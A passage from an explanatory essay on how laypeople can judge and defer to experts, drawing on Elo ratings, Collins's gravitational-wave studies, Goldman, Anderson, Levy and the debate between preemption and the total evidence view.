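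Chess ratings make it possible to put figures on this. In the Elo system, which most chess organisations use, a player facing an opponent rated d points higher can expect to score, per game,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts half. Over 100 games, a club player rated 1800 expects about 9 points against a master rated 2200 and about 1 point against a grandmaster rated 2600. He loses heavily to both, but he can tell them apart. A beginner rated 1000 expects about 0.1 points against the master and 0.01 against the grandmaster. She will almost certainly lose every game to each of them, and has no way of knowing from her own games which was the stronger. The formula is rough at such large gaps, where an odd half-point has more to do with the master's headache than with the beginner's skill.

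Even the club player needs a long match to tell the two stronger players apart, because, leaving draws aside, he would lose ten games out of ten to the master about 39% of the time. The beginner can use the same method to compare weaker players, since in 100 games she too expects about 9 points against a player rated 1400 and 1 against a player rated 1800. She can then use indirect calibration, identifying the 1800 player herself and asking him about the two stronger players.

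A layperson doesn't need skilled amateurs to compare a chess master with a grandmaster, because she can look up the results of their games against each other. Skilled amateurs matter most in fields like cardiology, where experts don't compete head to head.

### People who can talk a field's language

The person in the middle of a chain of trust can be someone who cannot do the work at all but has learned to discuss it with those who do. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this *interactional expertise* and distinguish it from *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work. They argue that someone can acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners for long enough. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, describe it as the medium in which peer reviewers, review committees and specialist journalists communicate.

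Harry Collins is himself the best-known case. He is a sociologist at Cardiff University who studied the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including other sociologists. He could not do their calculations or help build their instruments. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test in which he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions. Nine other physicists in the field read both sets of answers and tried to say which were his. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

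UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported that Collins had fooled the judges, but he insists that it was not a hoax and that he understood what he was saying. Collins and Evans report that the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove signs of personal style. The result therefore supports a claim about understanding a field in words, but does not show whether he could have spotted an error in a calculation.

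An argument Collins had in 2000 better shows what such a person can do. Barry Barish, the director of the American gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, was about to scale up from a 40-metre prototype to detectors 4 kilometres long. Collins, drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, suggested that the team did not yet understand the sources of noise well enough. Barish answered that the prototype had already reached the noise level they needed, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity.

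To most readers this sounds decisive. When Collins wrote up the exchange, he stopped there and challenged readers to work out what he had said next. He had asked whether the prototype used "power recycling", which puts more light into the instrument. It did not, although the large detectors would need it. Barish agreed that power recycling might bring new noise, but said this would be a hard engineering problem rather than a fundamental obstacle. Collins had found a real gap in the argument without showing that Barish was wrong. The exercise shows readers that they can follow every word of a clear explanation and still not know enough to think of such a question.

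In 2015, after some years of less contact with the field, Collins took a harder test. Four groups answered eight new questions: three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew his work, and Collins himself. Several groups of markers then scored the anonymous answers, with a maximum of 32 points. The average scores were:

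| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists marked their own colleagues eight points higher than the other physicists. The gap was four points when the markers were social scientists who knew something about the subject, and only two when they were social scientists who didn't. We would expect this pattern from the chess figures: the middle layer sees a real difference less clearly than the experts do, and laypeople hardly see it. But each of the smaller groups had only two markers, and individuals vary. When Collins later asked two physicists from other specialities to mark the answers, one gave the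 specialists 25 and the other physicists 18, while the second gave them 19 and 18.

Skilled amateurs also know things about scientists that aren't in any paper. In 1996 Joe Weber, whose early claims to have detected gravitational waves had caused a long controversy, published a paper linking his signals to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists what they thought of it and found that only he had read it, because they had stopped taking Weber seriously. An outsider would have seen a respectable paper that might deserve a Nobel Prize. In 2015 it still passed the automated screening of a website where physicists post their work.

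Such knowledge goes out of date. In the 2015 test, Collins was sure that the physicists had given a wrong reason for building detectors underground. He thought the main benefit was protection from changes in the air's gravitational pull as its density varied. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. He could correct that mistake with a few emails, but keeping up with the people was harder. When the physicists made their first detection in 2015, he roughly knew only 20 of the 45 senders of the emails he had saved from the first two days. He thought he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

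### Journalists and fact-checkers

Few journalists can spend ten years with one group of physicists. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) writes that reporters often lack the competence to judge whether experts' claims are valid, which he noticed in his own work during the Covid-19 pandemic. He cites a 2013 study of news in nine countries, in which experts made up 26% of the sources online, 19% in print and 10% on television. Some media scholars he discusses think journalists now believe their sources without checking unless something contradicts them. Quoting an expert makes this easy, because the expert rather than the reporter is responsible for the claim.

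A story by a journalist who only quotes an expert is at best as reliable as that expert. Reading several newspapers may not help much, because they may all quote the same person. Time describes a reporter on a Sunday shift who needs a comment on new dietary guidelines and calls a familiar name. If five papers call the same professor, their readers have one source. The professor also gains authority by appearing in the news, which makes the next call more likely. Journalists also influence scientists. Time mentions research in which scientists more often cited studies that the *New York Times* had covered than other studies of equal quality, so a paper's popularity among scientists may partly reflect an editor's decision to cover it.

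Fact-checkers are supposed to do more than relay what experts say, but someone has to know that they do it well. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper on people who carry information from experts to citizens, describes a circular problem for computer scientists who build AI systems to detect misinformation. They need to know that a system is reliable to know that a claim it flagged is false, but they need to know that the claims it flags are false to know that it is reliable. The paper argues for leaving the work mainly to many human intermediaries who challenge one another, with AI as only one source among them.

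Goldman's fraction suggests that would help when the fact-checkers use different evidence, because they will then sometimes catch each other's mistakes. Ten fact-checkers who consult the same database are close to being the guru's followers, even if they argue about style and tone. The arrangement is also less circular than it looks, since the truth of some claims comes out later, and anyone can then see how a fact-checker did on those.

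### Amateurs who overrate themselves

Skilled amateurs can do harm if they think they know more than they do. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term *epistemic trespassing* for passing judgement in a field where one lacks expertise, typically after earning a reputation in another. A standard example is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. Trespassers have trouble noticing that they are trespassing, because they often lack the knowledge they would need to recognise their mistake.

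The astronomers and astrophysicists in the 2015 test worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave specialists, yet as a group they averaged 2.4 out of 4 per question, where 2 meant "unconvincing", and did little better than the social scientists. The one who did best had attended the specialists' seminars, read their papers for review committees and followed the subject in popular magazines. Collins concludes that no one is an expert in science generally. A layperson would take an astrophysicist's word about gravitational waves, and the lay markers could hardly tell the astrophysicists' answers from the specialists'.

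Collins once tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, which led to another heated argument with the physicists. Collins and Evans call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. They suggest that anyone who claims to understand a field should ask whether they could pass as a member of it in a fair test of technical conversation and, if not, which questions they would fail to answer convincingly.

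An amateur who skips this step can badly mislead the people who rely on him. Suppose he rejects half of an expert's mistakes, like the careful family doctor, but also rejects 40% of the expert's correct verdicts because he does not understand them. His objection is then 0.4/0.5, or 0.8 times, as likely if the expert is right as if the expert is wrong, so it should reduce the expert's likelihood ratio only from 9 to about 7. But a patient who mistakes him for a careful checker will reduce it to 0.9, and so disregard nearly all the evidence that the expert's verdict provided.

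## How can a layperson tell which expert to trust?

Suppose one cardiologist tells a patient to have an operation, another tells him not to, and he has no family doctor to ask. Goldman called this the novice/2-expert problem, in which two people who claim to be experts contradict each other and a novice must decide which is more credible. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them. He also lacks the time, money or ability to learn cardiology before he has to decide. Goldman asked whether such a person can ever have good reason to believe one expert more than the other.

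He listed five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree with one or the other
- what "meta-experts", people who can judge expertise in the field, think of the two, including any qualifications they have awarded them
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

A novice can seldom assess experts' arguments, and agreement among experts adds little evidence if they all follow the same leader. Credentials, interests and track records look more promising, because a novice can apparently check them without learning the field.

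### Credentials

Goldman regarded a qualification as a kind of agreement. A medical school awards a degree when its examiners think a student has mastered the right methods and knows the basic facts, so the degree is only as good as the examiners' views. A college of astrology could examine its students just as strictly, but its diploma would only show that a graduate agrees with other astrologers. Goldman cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but that their expertise was very doubtful.

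Good qualifications show that someone was competent in the past, but that person may no longer be reliable. In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, who became famous as a virologist and later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Grundmann also warns against judging experts by how often they are cited, because scientists often cite papers that are controversial or merely survey a field.

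American judges, who are usually not scientists, have to decide which scientific testimony a jury may hear. From 1923 to 1993, the main test was whether the principle behind the testimony was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court then made general acceptance one of four criteria, another being peer review and publication, so judges still rely partly on what other experts think. Credentials can help a patient rule out someone who has never studied medicine, but they won't help him much in choosing between two cardiologists who both have good ones.

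### Interests and biases

An expert with a reason to lie deserves less trust, as Hardwig acknowledged, but self-interest can also distort an honest expert's judgement. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire. Her future work depends on how strongly she testifies today, which may influence what she sincerely believes.

Goldman cited a 1999 paper in which Friedberg and colleagues compared published studies of new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies.

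This doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's conclusions, since companies may have mainly paid for studies of drugs that they expected to do well. But suppose that both groups studied equally good drugs, that the nonprofit-funded studies were always right, and that the company-funded studies never reached an unfavourable conclusion about a good drug. Then 38 of every 100 drugs deserved an unfavourable conclusion, but only 5 received one in the company-funded studies. Of the other 95 drugs, 62 were good. A patient who learns that a company-funded study reached no unfavourable conclusion should therefore raise his probability that the drug is good from 62% to only 65%. He would learn far more from an unfavourable conclusion, since under these assumptions only bad drugs receive one.

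A bias that a whole field shares is harder for a novice to notice. Goldman suggested that researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money might habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. A field might also overlook evidence because it excludes people with certain points of view. In either case, a novice who asks other members of the field for a second opinion will probably get one with the same bias.

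### How a novice can keep score

Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence. But it is unclear how a novice could use it, since scoring the expert's past answers requires knowing the correct ones, which a novice by definition doesn't.

His solution was to point out that laypeople can be unable to check a statement at one time and find it obvious later. He called such a statement *esoteric* while they cannot check it and *exoteric* once they can. His example was the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22nd 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can infer that she has some special way of knowing, even if he doesn't know what it is.

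A driver may not know what is wrong with his car, but he can tell whether it starts after the mechanic has worked on it. To judge a doctor's treatment this way, he would also need to know how quickly people recover without it.

Success is more impressive when there were many ways to fail. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, about one of them will get all ten right. But nobody lands a spacecraft on the moon by guessing which series of steps will work.

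A few good track records can also give a novice reason to trust many other people. If an astronomer has predicted eclipses correctly for years, her students have probably learned some of her methods, and her opinion of other astronomers deserves some weight. The novice can therefore have a reason to trust credentials besides the examiners' opinion of themselves. But Goldman admitted that a novice can only occasionally find the track records he needs. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses.

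### Fields without a score

Grundmann thinks track records work for astrophysics, experimental physics and chemistry, and for engineers who design or repair devices. He also mentions weather and pandemic forecasts. He doesn't count biology, history, politics, mathematics or philosophy as predictive sciences in this sense. Even in physics, many predictions can be checked only through laboratory readings that a layperson could not interpret.

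Whether laypeople can check an expert's claim often depends more on the type of claim than on the field. A biologist's claim that a vaccine prevents a disease has consequences that people can count, while her claim about how an extinct animal behaved may have none. The philosopher Neil Levy notes that even a mechanic's record is only partly visible. A driver can tell that his new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

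Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if it has no test an outsider can apply and no connection to a field that has one. Pure mathematics is probably not a cognitive island, because engineers use so much of it in things that visibly work. Moral philosophy is a better candidate. In such a field, people need good judgement about the subject to recognise it in others. Someone with poor judgement may choose a teacher who shares his mistakes, and years of lessons will then make him more confident in his choice.

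### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, was more optimistic. Citizens of a democracy have to judge policies that depend on science they cannot assess. She argued that they can still judge which scientists to trust and whether those scientists agree, and that a high-school education and access to the web are enough for this. Her criteria cover four things:

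| What to judge | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Expertise | A scale that rises from laypeople, through people with science degrees and scientists from other fields, to scientists who publish in the field, those whose work their colleagues build on, and the field's leaders |
| Honesty | Warning signs such as conflicts of interest, plagiarism, faked or selectively reported data, and misrepresenting opponents |
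| Responsibility towards other researchers | Warning signs such as avoiding peer review, refusing to share data, repeating a claim without answering its refutation, and promoting crackpot theories |
| Consensus | Reviews of the published research, surveys of trustworthy experts, and statements by leading bodies such as national academies |

Anderson advised laypeople to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts reach a consensus. After that, they should accept it even if a few scientists dissent.

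She tried the criteria on the claim that human activity is warming the climate, using little more than Wikipedia and the pages it linked to. She quickly found evidence of a consensus. A survey of published papers on climate science had found that 75% endorsed the claim or took it for granted, 25% took no position, and none rejected it. In another survey, 97% of climatologists actively publishing on climate change agreed that human activity contributed significantly to it. Thirty-two national science academies had endorsed the claim.

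The Oregon Petition, on the other side, claimed 31,072 signatures. Only 3,697 of the signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in a climate-related subject, and found one active climate researcher and six people who said they would no longer sign. The petition's organisers also failed on honesty if they were responsible for a report that circulated with it, which was laid out to look like an article from a prestigious journal, with a false volume number and publication date.

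Anderson judged responsibility by how each side handled criticism. In 1998 and 1999 three climate scientists published a reconstruction of past temperatures that showed a steep and unprecedented recent rise. Critics attacked it, and the US National Academy of Sciences found errors but confirmed the main result. One of the three published a corrected version with better data, and other researchers found the same pattern by different methods. Some opponents ignored all of this and kept alleging fraud.

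Anderson called her criteria easy to apply, but in a 2010 Gallup poll only 50% of Americans believed that human activity had caused global warming, down from 61% in 2007. She blamed this on misleading news reports, people's tendency to live among others who share their politics, and what the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues call cultural cognition, or judging factual claims by how well they fit one's values.

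Kahan's group showed people photographs and impressive academic credentials of supposed climate experts. When the experts said that global warming was a serious risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communal values agreed that they were trustworthy and knowledgeable, compared with 23% of people who favoured hierarchy and individualism. When the same experts said that the risk was low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second agreed.

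Everyone in this experiment saw strong credentials, but many judged the experts by their conclusions. This can be reasonable, since someone who is sure the earth is round has good reason to doubt a geographer who says it is flat. But Goldman's novice has no opinions on the subject that he trusts enough to judge experts by, and the experiment suggests that few people are novices in this sense about climate change.

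### Does it take an expert to use the criteria?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) accepts that Goldman and Anderson proposed the right criteria, but argues that only someone with expertise can apply them well when experts persistently disagree.

Experts on both sides of a dispute can have interests that might bias them. People who deny climate change say that climate scientists, like researchers funded by oil companies, have a financial motive, because they need grants. Many scientists do depend on grants for their salaries, and they also care about prestige. An expert may be able to explain why an oil company's money distorts research more than a government's does, but a novice will find it hard to tell. The tobacco industry made such judgements even harder by funding genuine research into rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking.

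In long-running disputes, both sides can usually produce people with excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, for example, was an ally of those who wanted to cast doubt on inconvenient science. The two sides may also disagree about the experts' track records. Levy cites an estimate that the 2008 recession caused more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in wealthy countries, and other evidence that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession. If researchers cannot agree on how many people a past recession killed, a novice cannot tell whether an economist correctly predicted how many people would die from the economic effects of a Covid-19 lockdown. Levy adds that when a track record is easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute.

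He compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who makes judgements outside her own field. If a physicist is unreliable at judging which epidemiologists are right, a novice is unlikely to do better.

Levy thinks people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a television channel will trust the guests it introduces as experts. Both may check credentials conscientiously. If one of them ends up with false beliefs, it is usually because he started by trusting the wrong institutions.

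Worsnip similarly argues in *Deference to Experts* that most of Anderson's signs of expertise are signs of status, which won't persuade someone who believes that scientific institutions only reward people who accept climate change. Experts are easy to find if an expert is anyone with the right status, but they aren't always reliable. If an expert is someone who is actually reliable, laypeople should usually defer to experts but will struggle to find them.

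Even the cancer-drug figures support Levy. A patient who uses them to discount a company-funded study is trusting the researchers who compiled them and the journal that published them. Levy's argument is weaker when a layperson can see the outcome, as with an eclipse or a repaired car. The patient doesn't need to trust a university to see that astronomers are good at predicting eclipses. But this is only slight evidence that cardiologists are good at choosing operations, so he still has to take a lot on trust.

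### When everyone can see the track records

Novices might still have trouble deciding which expert to trust even if everyone's track record were public and accurate. Huang's *Track Records* used a computer simulation to test whether a community of scientists would recognise its own experts under those conditions. The simulation includes no laypeople, but its results matter to anyone who relies on scientists' opinions of one another.

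The scientists are trying to find out how often a biased coin lands heads, and they consider six possibilities, from 0% to 100%. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her beliefs, with some random error. Some scientists make larger errors than others. She also averages the beliefs of the colleagues with the best track records, and combines the two:

new belief = c × belief from her own evidence + (1 − c) × colleagues' average belief

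The number c lies between 0 and 1 and varies from one scientist to another. A scientist whose c is 1 ignores her colleagues completely. The scientists also vary in how selective they are, with some consulting only the top 5% of the community and others the top half.

A scientist's track record is her average score for predicting the next toss. If she gives heads a 30% chance, she scores 1 − 0.3², or 0.91, when the coin lands tails, and 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, when it lands heads. Everyone can see everyone else's record.

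Huang ran the simulation 600 times and compared it with a version in which the scientists rated one another but formed their beliefs alone. The scientists who listened to colleagues with good records were less accurate on average. The community also became much worse at recognising its most accurate members.

The trouble starts in the early rounds, when some scientists have good records through luck. Others adopt these scientists' beliefs, so the errors in those beliefs spread. By the time the records are long enough to be informative, the scientists' beliefs are too similar for the records to separate them. For example, suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and one scientist predicts 70% and another 72%. The first scores better by an average of only 0.0004 points per toss, which would take thousands of tosses to distinguish from luck.

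Huang tried two remedies. The scientists' accuracy improved greatly when they waited until the 51st round before consulting anyone, but only modestly when half of them chose colleagues at random instead of by track record. Both would be hard to put into practice, because experiments are expensive and each scientist has a reason to consult the colleagues with the best records.

The simulation is very simple, and Huang discusses a similar one by Bruner and Holman that had a better result. In that one, scientists learn only gradually whom to consult, and the unreliable ones end up listening to the reliable ones. Public track records can therefore help or harm a community, depending partly on how quickly people act on them. A layperson should be wary of a scientist whose reputation rests on a few early successes, even if the whole field now agrees with her.

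### Better institutions instead of better novices

Grundmann believes that laypeople should start by trusting science as an institution. When science works properly, it trains its members, lets them compete openly and rewards critical thinking. Laypeople can therefore treat scientists as experts by default and believe what most of them agree on. Laypeople should stop doing so if they learn that the institution has broken down, as Soviet biology did when it excluded opponents of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko.

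Grundmann applies this to a German dispute about nitrogen oxides, which diesel cars emit. In 2018 the German Society for Pneumology drew on 400 scientific papers to argue that these gases could harm elderly and ill people even below the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, published a reply that 113 other people signed. He argued that if such small amounts were toxic, regular smokers would die within months, because they inhale far higher concentrations.

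In January 2019 Köhler debated the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on television. Both were professors. Köhler was quick and clear, while Wichmann spoke awkwardly and cited one study after another, and the audience didn't know whom to believe. Grundmann points out that viewers could have looked both men up on Wikipedia. Wichmann was researching the effects of nitrogen oxides, and most scientists in the field agreed with him. Köhler ran a hospital and had never researched the subject.

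This would have been good advice for a viewer who trusted science, but it would not have helped one who suspected that the researchers wanted diesel cars off the road. Levy and Worsnip describe this problem.

Levy concludes that philosophers can give novices little useful advice, and that it would be better to change the institutions around novices. When people began to trade with strangers, buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation, so governments intervened and traders set up trade associations and stock exchanges. Levy wants similar measures for knowledge, so that reliable news sources reach more people, genuine experts are easier to notice than charlatans, and institutions the public already trusts endorse well-tested claims. As Levy describes them, Anderson's remedies rely more on conversation between political opponents and exposure to a wider range of information.

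Levy admits that his proposal could give governments, companies or individuals too much power, which they would be tempted to abuse. Bad expert advice can also be harder to detect than bad goods. A shopper who buys milk from an approved dairy will notice if it is sour, and enough complaints may force the inspectors to do better. But if an institution endorses the wrong experts on a question with no checkable outcome, the public may never find out.

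## Once an expert is identified, how much should their judgement count?

Suppose the patient has found a cardiologist he has good reason to trust, and she recommends the operation. He had already read about it and concluded that he would be better off without it. Her recommendation should clearly affect what he believes, but what should happen to his own reasons? On one view, called *preemption*, her judgement should replace them. On the *total evidence view*, her judgement is one strong reason, which he should weigh together with his own.

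### The case for preemption

The idea began with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about people's authority to tell others what to do. He thought such authority is normally justified by showing that people act better on their own reasons by following instructions than by deciding for themselves. Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief in a 2012 book. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) explains that we should treat someone as an authority if we conscientiously judge that we are more likely to reach the truth by believing what she believes than by trying to work it out ourselves. Her belief then replaces our other reasons instead of being added to them.

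Raz supported this with what philosophers now call the track-record argument. Suppose that over the years the patient asks the cardiologist 100 yes-or-no questions about his heart. She is right 90% of the time. He also forms his own opinion each time, and is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the answers should divide like this:

| | He is right | He is wrong |
|---|---|---|
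| She is right | 54 | 36 |
| She is wrong | 6 | 4 |

They disagree on 42 questions, and she is right on 36 of those, or 86%. If he always follows her, he gets 90 answers right. If he overrides her in a third of their disagreements, without knowing which ones she got wrong, he gains two correct answers and loses twelve, so his score falls to 80. Raz concluded that someone in this position can match the authority only by letting her judgement replace his own entirely.

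The philosopher Arnon Keren accepts preemption but rejects this argument for it. In Raz's example about selling shares, the only options are to sell or not to sell, but a believer can also suspend judgement. If the patient did so whenever he and the cardiologist disagreed, he would hold four false beliefs instead of ten. But he would also give up 36 true beliefs to avoid those six false ones, which makes sense only if he thinks a false belief is more than six times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that the patient will do best by following the authority in this as well. She allows that someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about having true ones might reasonably suspend judgement more often.

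Keren argues that trusting people means lowering one's guard, and that a listener who still weighs what they say against his own reasons has not done so. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, replies that trust comes in degrees, so a listener can trust someone while lowering his guard only partly. He adds that Keren has not shown when it is rational to trust someone that completely.

### What weighing changes

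On the total evidence view, the patient can combine the two opinions using likelihood ratios, so he doesn't have to override anyone at random. The cardiologist's opinion has a ratio of 9, and his own has a ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If he starts from even odds and they disagree, the odds that she is right are 9/1.5, or 6 to 1 (86%). If they agree, the odds that they are right are 9 × 1.5, or 13.5 to 1 (93%).

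He therefore sides with the cardiologist every time, as he would if he preempted, and also gets 90 answers right. The track-record argument shows that giving one's own opinion too much weight is a mistake, but not that giving it any weight is. The two views differ only in how confident he should be. If the cardiologist is always 90% sure and he adopts her confidence along with her verdict, he will be 90% sure whether or not his own opinion matched hers.

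In *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, Popowicz gives the preemptionist's reply that if an authority is 78% confident of something and I let my contrary reasons pull me below 78%, I have moved away from the person most likely to have the right level of confidence. In the example, however, the patient becomes slightly more accurate by moving away from the expert's figure. Under the scoring rule in Huang's simulation, where a perfect forecast scores 1, he would average 0.910 by copying her judgement and 0.911 by weighing it against his own reasons.

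This small difference can still change what he should do. Suppose he suspects that he is allergic to a drug, and she is 90% sure that he isn't. She puts the chance of an allergy at 10%, but when he also weighs his own opinion, he gets 14%. If an allergy test is worth the trouble whenever the chance is above 12%, he should have the test, even though her estimate alone would lead him to skip it.

The verdicts themselves would differ if the patient's evidence on some question were stronger than the doctor's. He might remember that the same drug once put him in hospital in another country, and know that this isn't in his medical notes. If that memory has a likelihood ratio of 50, it easily outweighs the doctor's evidence, which has a ratio of 9. Popowicz contrasts a patient, who knows his own symptoms first-hand, with a non-physicist who asks Peter Higgs about subatomic particles. Whatever the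 non-physicist has noticed about everyday objects is probably irrelevant to quarks, and Higgs has noticed it too.

The two views give the same answer when the layperson's opinion adds nothing to the expert's. If the patient is equally likely to agree with the cardiologist whether she is right or wrong, he is like Goldman's non-discriminating reflector, and weighing leaves him at 90% in every case. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often laypeople know something the expert hasn't already taken into account.

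Preemptionists think this is rare, and warn that a layperson who adds his own reasons to the expert's opinion will count them twice. Jäger doubts that this is double counting. If I believe something for one reason, and then learn that an authority believes it partly for the same reason, I have learned something new, and he sees no obstacle to adding it to the reason I already had. But two reasons can be different and still overlap. If a doctor diagnoses an infection partly because the patient has a fever, the patient shouldn't count the fever again and become more confident than the doctor.

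Jäger also reports the philosopher Katherine Dormandy's argument that an authority's belief and an independent reason together support a claim better than the authority's belief alone. This is correct in the example, where agreement raises the patient's confidence from 90% to 93%. But it holds only if the patient's reason still makes the claim more probable once he knows what the authority thinks, which the fever does not do.

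A layperson often can't tell which situation he is in. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight that would pass through a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called the plan nonsense, told him to fly a different way at 5,500 feet, and climbed into his own plane without explaining. Bocheński followed him. The instructor may have known something that made the calculations irrelevant, or he may never have considered them.

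Grundmann and the philosopher Jan Constantin try to save preemption by limiting an expert's authority. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks up on a clear night and sees nothing, he can believe his eyes. They argue that he isn't weighing his reasons against an authority's, because the astronomer has no special authority over what anyone can see. Jäger points out that, oddly, she would lose her authority on the matter even if he looked up and saw the comet. The total evidence view doesn't have this problem, because on that view seeing the comet is very strong evidence that she was right.

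### Four thousand pills and other objections

Critics have raised three further objections to preemption, and Lange applies them to AI systems in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025). In the best known, a doctor who has always given sensible advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. If her judgement replaces all his own reasons, he seems to have no grounds for refusing.

The likelihood ratio gives the right answer here. Suppose that one patient in a million needs 4,000 pills, that the doctor always says so when a patient does, and that she mistakenly recommends 4,000 pills in one consultation in 100,000. Her advice then has a likelihood ratio of 100,000, but because so few patients need that many pills, the odds that it is correct are still only about 1 to 10.

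Zagzebski thinks preemptionists can agree. The patient is surer that nobody should take 4,000 pills than he is that his doctor is an authority, so he should stop treating her as one. Zagzebski discusses a similar case in which a Catholic decides that the Church is no more likely than he is to be right about a particular teaching. He may then reject the teaching, but the more often he does this, the less reason he will have to regard the Church as an authority at all.

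This reply is sensible, but it concedes a good deal. The patient knows that the advice is absurd only because of what he already believes about pills, and the doctor's judgement was supposed to replace those reasons. A preemptionist can say that the patient still has those reasons and may use them to decide whether the doctor is an authority, but not to decide how many pills to take. But a patient who does this is in practice weighing his own evidence against the doctor's word.

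A similar problem arises when he is unsure how reliable she is. If he is 80% confident that the cardiologist is right 90% of the time, and thinks that otherwise she is guessing, he should expect her to be right 82% of the time. When they disagree, the chance that she is right is then 75% instead of 86%. Zagzebski accepts that authority comes in degrees, and that this matters when authorities compete. But she thinks degrees don't fully describe the authorities people invest themselves in, since nobody says they are 70% sure of one religion and 68% sure of another.

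The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raises another objection, about people who grow up in corrupt communities. Someone raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that their leaders are more likely than he is to find the truth. If he preempts, he seems to have no way to correct what they teach him. Grundmann suggests that a layperson can still reject a claim if other authorities disagree, if it contains a logical mistake, or if it conflicts with what is known in another field. Jäger replies that in a thoroughly corrupt society none of these warning signs may be available.

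Jäger thinks preemptionists can avoid the objection by counting people as authorities only if they really are better placed to know, which racist leaders are not. He admits this doesn't help anyone who has chosen the wrong leaders. The total evidence view doesn't help such a person much either, because most of his evidence comes from the same community. But if he meets someone who is nothing like what his leaders describe, he can at least count that against the leaders.

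The remaining objection is that preemption makes people give up their own grounds for a belief. If a student correctly proves a theorem and then hears from her teacher that it is true, preemption means she should now believe it because the teacher does, and no longer because of her proof. Jäger calls this "unhinging" a belief from its proper basis, and thinks it looks like a step backwards. Good teachers also want pupils to learn which of their reasons are good, and pupils can't learn this by setting all of them aside. Some critics also doubt that people can stop relying on a reason they still think is good, and Zagzebski agrees that the psychology needs investigation.

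Popowicz reports that Zagzebski accepts some loss here. When people must choose between having more true beliefs and having beliefs that reflect all their reasons, she thinks they should choose more true beliefs. But the patient with the 100 questions doesn't face this choice, since he gets 90 right answers either way.

### Experts who doubt themselves

Philosophers who work with probabilities have tried to state exactly what deference requires. The strictest principle, usually called Reflection, is

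P(claim, given that the expert's probability for it is t) = t

If a patient learns that his doctor is 70% confident that a treatment will work, he should become 70% confident too. This is preemption expressed in probabilities, since the patient's earlier opinion makes no difference.

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain why Reflection fails for *modest* experts, who are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose a patient wants to defer to whichever of two doctors, Adler and Brandt, has the better judgement, but he doesn't know which one does. Adler is 80% confident that she does. If the patient supposes that Adler has the better judgement, Reflection requires him to adopt all of her opinions on that supposition, including her 80% confidence that she has the better judgement. But on that supposition, his own probability that she does must be 100%.

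Any self-doubt produces this contradiction, so Reflection would allow people to defer only to experts who are certain of their own expertise. Such certainty would be a poor criterion for choosing an expert, such as a doctor.

One repair, called New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Adler would then be 100% confident too, and the contradiction disappears. But this principle is too weak. A forecaster might give rain a 20% chance whenever it is going to rain and an 80% chance whenever it is going to stay dry. Anyone who knew this and let her bet for them would expect to lose every time. Yet if she knew the pattern and learned that her forecast was the expert one, she could work out the weather, and her opinions would then be perfect. A listener can therefore satisfy New Reflection while knowing that her actual forecasts are backwards.

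### Letting the expert decide

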